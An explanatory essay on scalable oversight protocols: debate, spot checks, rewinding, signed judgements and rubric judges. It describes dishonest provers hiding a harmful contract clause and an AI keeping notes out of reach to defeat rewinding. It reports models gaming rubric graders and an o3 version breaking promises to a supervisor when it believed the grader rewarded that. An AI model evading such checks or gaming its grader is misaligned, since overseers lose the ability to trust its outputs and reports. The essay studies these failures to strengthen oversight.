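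Longer disputes can narrow to one small question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system, the coder, writes a pull request and another, the critic, criticises it. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

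With ideal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE this way. The result relativises, because the judge only has to answer ordinary questions.

But debate relies on one debater being honest and as capable as its opponent. The 2018 proposal acknowledged that the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Training is supposed to encourage honesty by rewarding each debater for defeating the other. If both systems were nevertheless trying to get the bad contract approved, neither would mention clause 212.

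### Obfuscated arguments

Even an honest debater of equal ability can lose. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges, claims that each range contains no factor, and challenges the opponent to say which claim is false. Both debaters know that one claim is false, but an opponent who can't factor the number can only guess which.

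Here the judge could run the primality test, but many questions have no such test. If the opponent of a long argument finds no flaw, the judge can't tell whether the argument is sound or has a flaw that is too hard to find. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, after it arose naturally in experiments.

A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the pull request, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to avoid so much writing, and first proposed "prover-estimator debate" in 2025:

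1. The prover divides the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debaters divide that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question that a person can answer.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 0.1% chance of containing a factor. If the prover can't factor the number either, it can't reliably identify a range where this estimate is badly wrong, so the estimator wins without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing.

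However, honest arguments of the same form also fail. Suppose the number really is prime and the prover uses the same 1,000 ranges. A doubt of 0.1% about each range is too small to dispute, but together these doubts add up to one expected factor. The prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. A stable argument may exist for a program with many overlapping tests, because the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

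The first version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it.

### Spot checks on a 500-clause contract

Chen, Kalai and Xi replace the second debater with an assumption that the computation is robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. A dishonest prover must therefore falsify more than that fraction to pass off a wrong result, so random checks will probably find a false answer.

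Suppose at least 10% of the clauses in every bad contract are bad, which is 50 in a contract of 500. The chance that 29 random checks miss all of them is at most 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. A contract of 50,000 clauses would also need only 29 checks. In general, if at least a fraction ε of the clauses are bad, finding one with 95% probability takes about 3/ε checks, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for clean trials.

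Now suppose one clause ruins the contract by making the buyer liable for unlimited damages. If the lawyer checks 29 clauses, she has about a 6% chance of finding it, and she has to check 475 to have a 95% chance. With five bad clauses, she has about a 26% chance of finding at least one in 29 checks, and needs 225 checks for a 95% chance.

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single answer wouldn't mean much. They suggest creating it through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a lawyer's honest mistake but doesn't help to find a single bad clause. If five lawyers judge each of the 500 clauses, a dishonest prover can hide the bad clause by falsifying three of the 2,500 answers. That is 0.12%, compared with 0.2% when one lawyer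 judged each clause, so random checks are even less likely to find the lie.

A system trying to harm the buyer would put the harm in as few clauses as possible. The overseer can limit how much harm one clause can do. For example, a lawyer could write a clause that caps the buyer's total liability and overrides the rest of the contract.

For a simple list of clauses, the overseer can do the sampling without any protocol. In a real review, though, the question about clause 40 may depend on how the lawyer read a definition in clause 2. Chen, Kalai and Xi's method also covers questions that depend on earlier answers. The prover commits to a complete list of questions and answers and proves that they lead to the claimed result. The verifier then asks the real oracle a random sample of the questions.

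The prover must not know in advance which answers will be checked, or it could put its false answers elsewhere. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, use a private key to keep the selection secret. They also prove that if the proof is a single message, a fixed public procedure with only short public parameters cannot check it with few questions, even for robust computations.

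### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the overseer's control over the computer that runs the AI system. The overseer saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no record of the first question.

Rewinding removes the need for cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI systems are putting cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. But the guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind. The message board that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face break-in could have been such a place.

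Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small AI classifier that identifies the correct digit 59.4% of the time from only six pixels of an image. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The largest version used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million.

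The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 as the computation grew from 256 sets to 67 million. The chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion, for the same reason as with the 29 clauses. Changing the vote would typically have required falsifying about 31% of the answers, and the chance that 77 random checks miss every false one is 0.69⁷⁷, or less than one in two trillion.

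At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation. Below about seven million sets, it took longer than running the computation, although the protocol would become worthwhile at a much smaller size if querying the oracle took more work. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

The experiment shows that the protocol is efficient, but the task didn't need the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. They also chose 50 images for which the vote was robust, so the results don't show how often real tasks are robust.

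### Signed judgements

If a single answer can decide the result, the judge can instead digitally sign every answer. The prover then supplies a short proof that it has a valid signature for each answer and that the answers lead to the result. Goldwasser and Kalai show that anyone can check such a proof without consulting the judge, even if the computation isn't robust.

Signatures can also keep the evidence private. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of an employer who needs to know whether someone is fit to work at heights. A doctor answers questions about the person's medical records and signs the answers, so the employer can check the conclusion without seeing the records. Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method can provide this privacy for every computation that uses an unsigned oracle, even if the checker does far more work.

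Signing saves work only for later checkers. A lawyer still has to judge all 500 clauses once, because the prover needs the lawyer's signature on each answer. With spot checks, the prover could instead predict the lawyer's answers, and the lawyer would judge only a sample of the clauses, though a wrong prediction might cause the overseer to reject a good contract.

### When the judge is wrong

None of these protocols corrects a lawyer who reads clause 212 and wrongly accepts it. Critiques might prevent some such mistakes. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who received these critiques found about 50% more flaws.

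The same researchers compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw to a person. They called the difference the discriminator–critique gap, and their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they didn't express as critiques. If a model can detect a flaw but not explain it, the overseer is warned about the answer but has no certificate to check.

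Training a model to win people's approval can make their judgement less reliable. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested people who had a few minutes to judge each answer. After such training, the model's answers were more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming tasks. Both experiments used models that are now very old, but current training methods carry the same risk.

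### Rubrics

A rubric divides one large judgement into several smaller ones. For a medical question, the criteria might include "names the right drug" and "gives both the dose and the duration". An AI judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

*R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).*

Developers use these scores to train models on questions that no program can mark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works with a weak and a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

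Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate health benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that did not show up in the weak judge's own scores.

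The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that gave the dose but not the duration, credited an answer with a claim it hadn't made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. A second AI judge may therefore add less protection than a second independent check would.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when a model was trained with the strong judge, AI judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, while AI judges without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a longer answer could score well despite its errors.

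The panel can be wrong too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks whether the scores of the training judge and a stronger judge drift apart during training. A fixed bias in either judge affects the size of the gap but can't make it grow.

Models trained on rubrics also learn to flatter the judge, praise their own answers and write at unnecessary length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes such tricks harder by using a fixed program to check every criterion it can, and by showing the AI judge only the evidence it needs to assess the rest.

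### Models that aim to please the grader

A model can also learn to infer what its grader rewards and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what people intend, such a model behaves just like one trying to do what they intend, so good scores can't distinguish the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believe about the grader.

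Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that neither could finish without breaking a promise to a supervisor.

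| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues put the information in training documents rather than in the instructions because the model might have disbelieved the instructions or recognised that it was being tested. The documents had to describe both the grader and the developers, because a model that wanted to please its developers might otherwise have assumed that they agreed with the grader.

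These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the experiments covered only coding tasks, so the percentages don't apply directly to models that people use. But further training made the model more sensitive to the grader, which is still a problem for overseers. An overseer who sees the late version keep its promise 91% of the time might conclude that it is honest, even though it would usually break the promise if it believed the grader rewarded that.

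### Leike on hard fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in a mixed assessment in January 2026, *Alignment is not solved*, that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" (difficult tasks with no clear-cut measure of success) despite working on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so the team's methods had little to improve.

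Automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but Leike thought that researchers could make many parts of it measurable. An automated auditor can measure how often a model misbehaves, and automated attackers can test the safeguards around it. In other areas, he suggested writing a rubric, training against it and revising it until it is hard to exploit. Anthropic's automated researchers, described earlier, later made this kind of measurable progress on ten known failures.

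A commenter objected that fuzzy judgements run through the whole research process, including choices about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. If closely related models make all those choices, they may make the same mistakes, with no independent group to notice. Leike agreed that shared mistakes were a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. He also thought most of the small judgements didn't matter much.

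Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that his plan for revising rubrics would need a comparison of whole answers, made without the rubric, for each revision. Their model scored better on the rubric while its answers got worse, and they noticed because they had judges make such a comparison. People could do this on a random sample of answers, which should be enough to detect a widespread decline in quality but could easily miss a rare, serious error.
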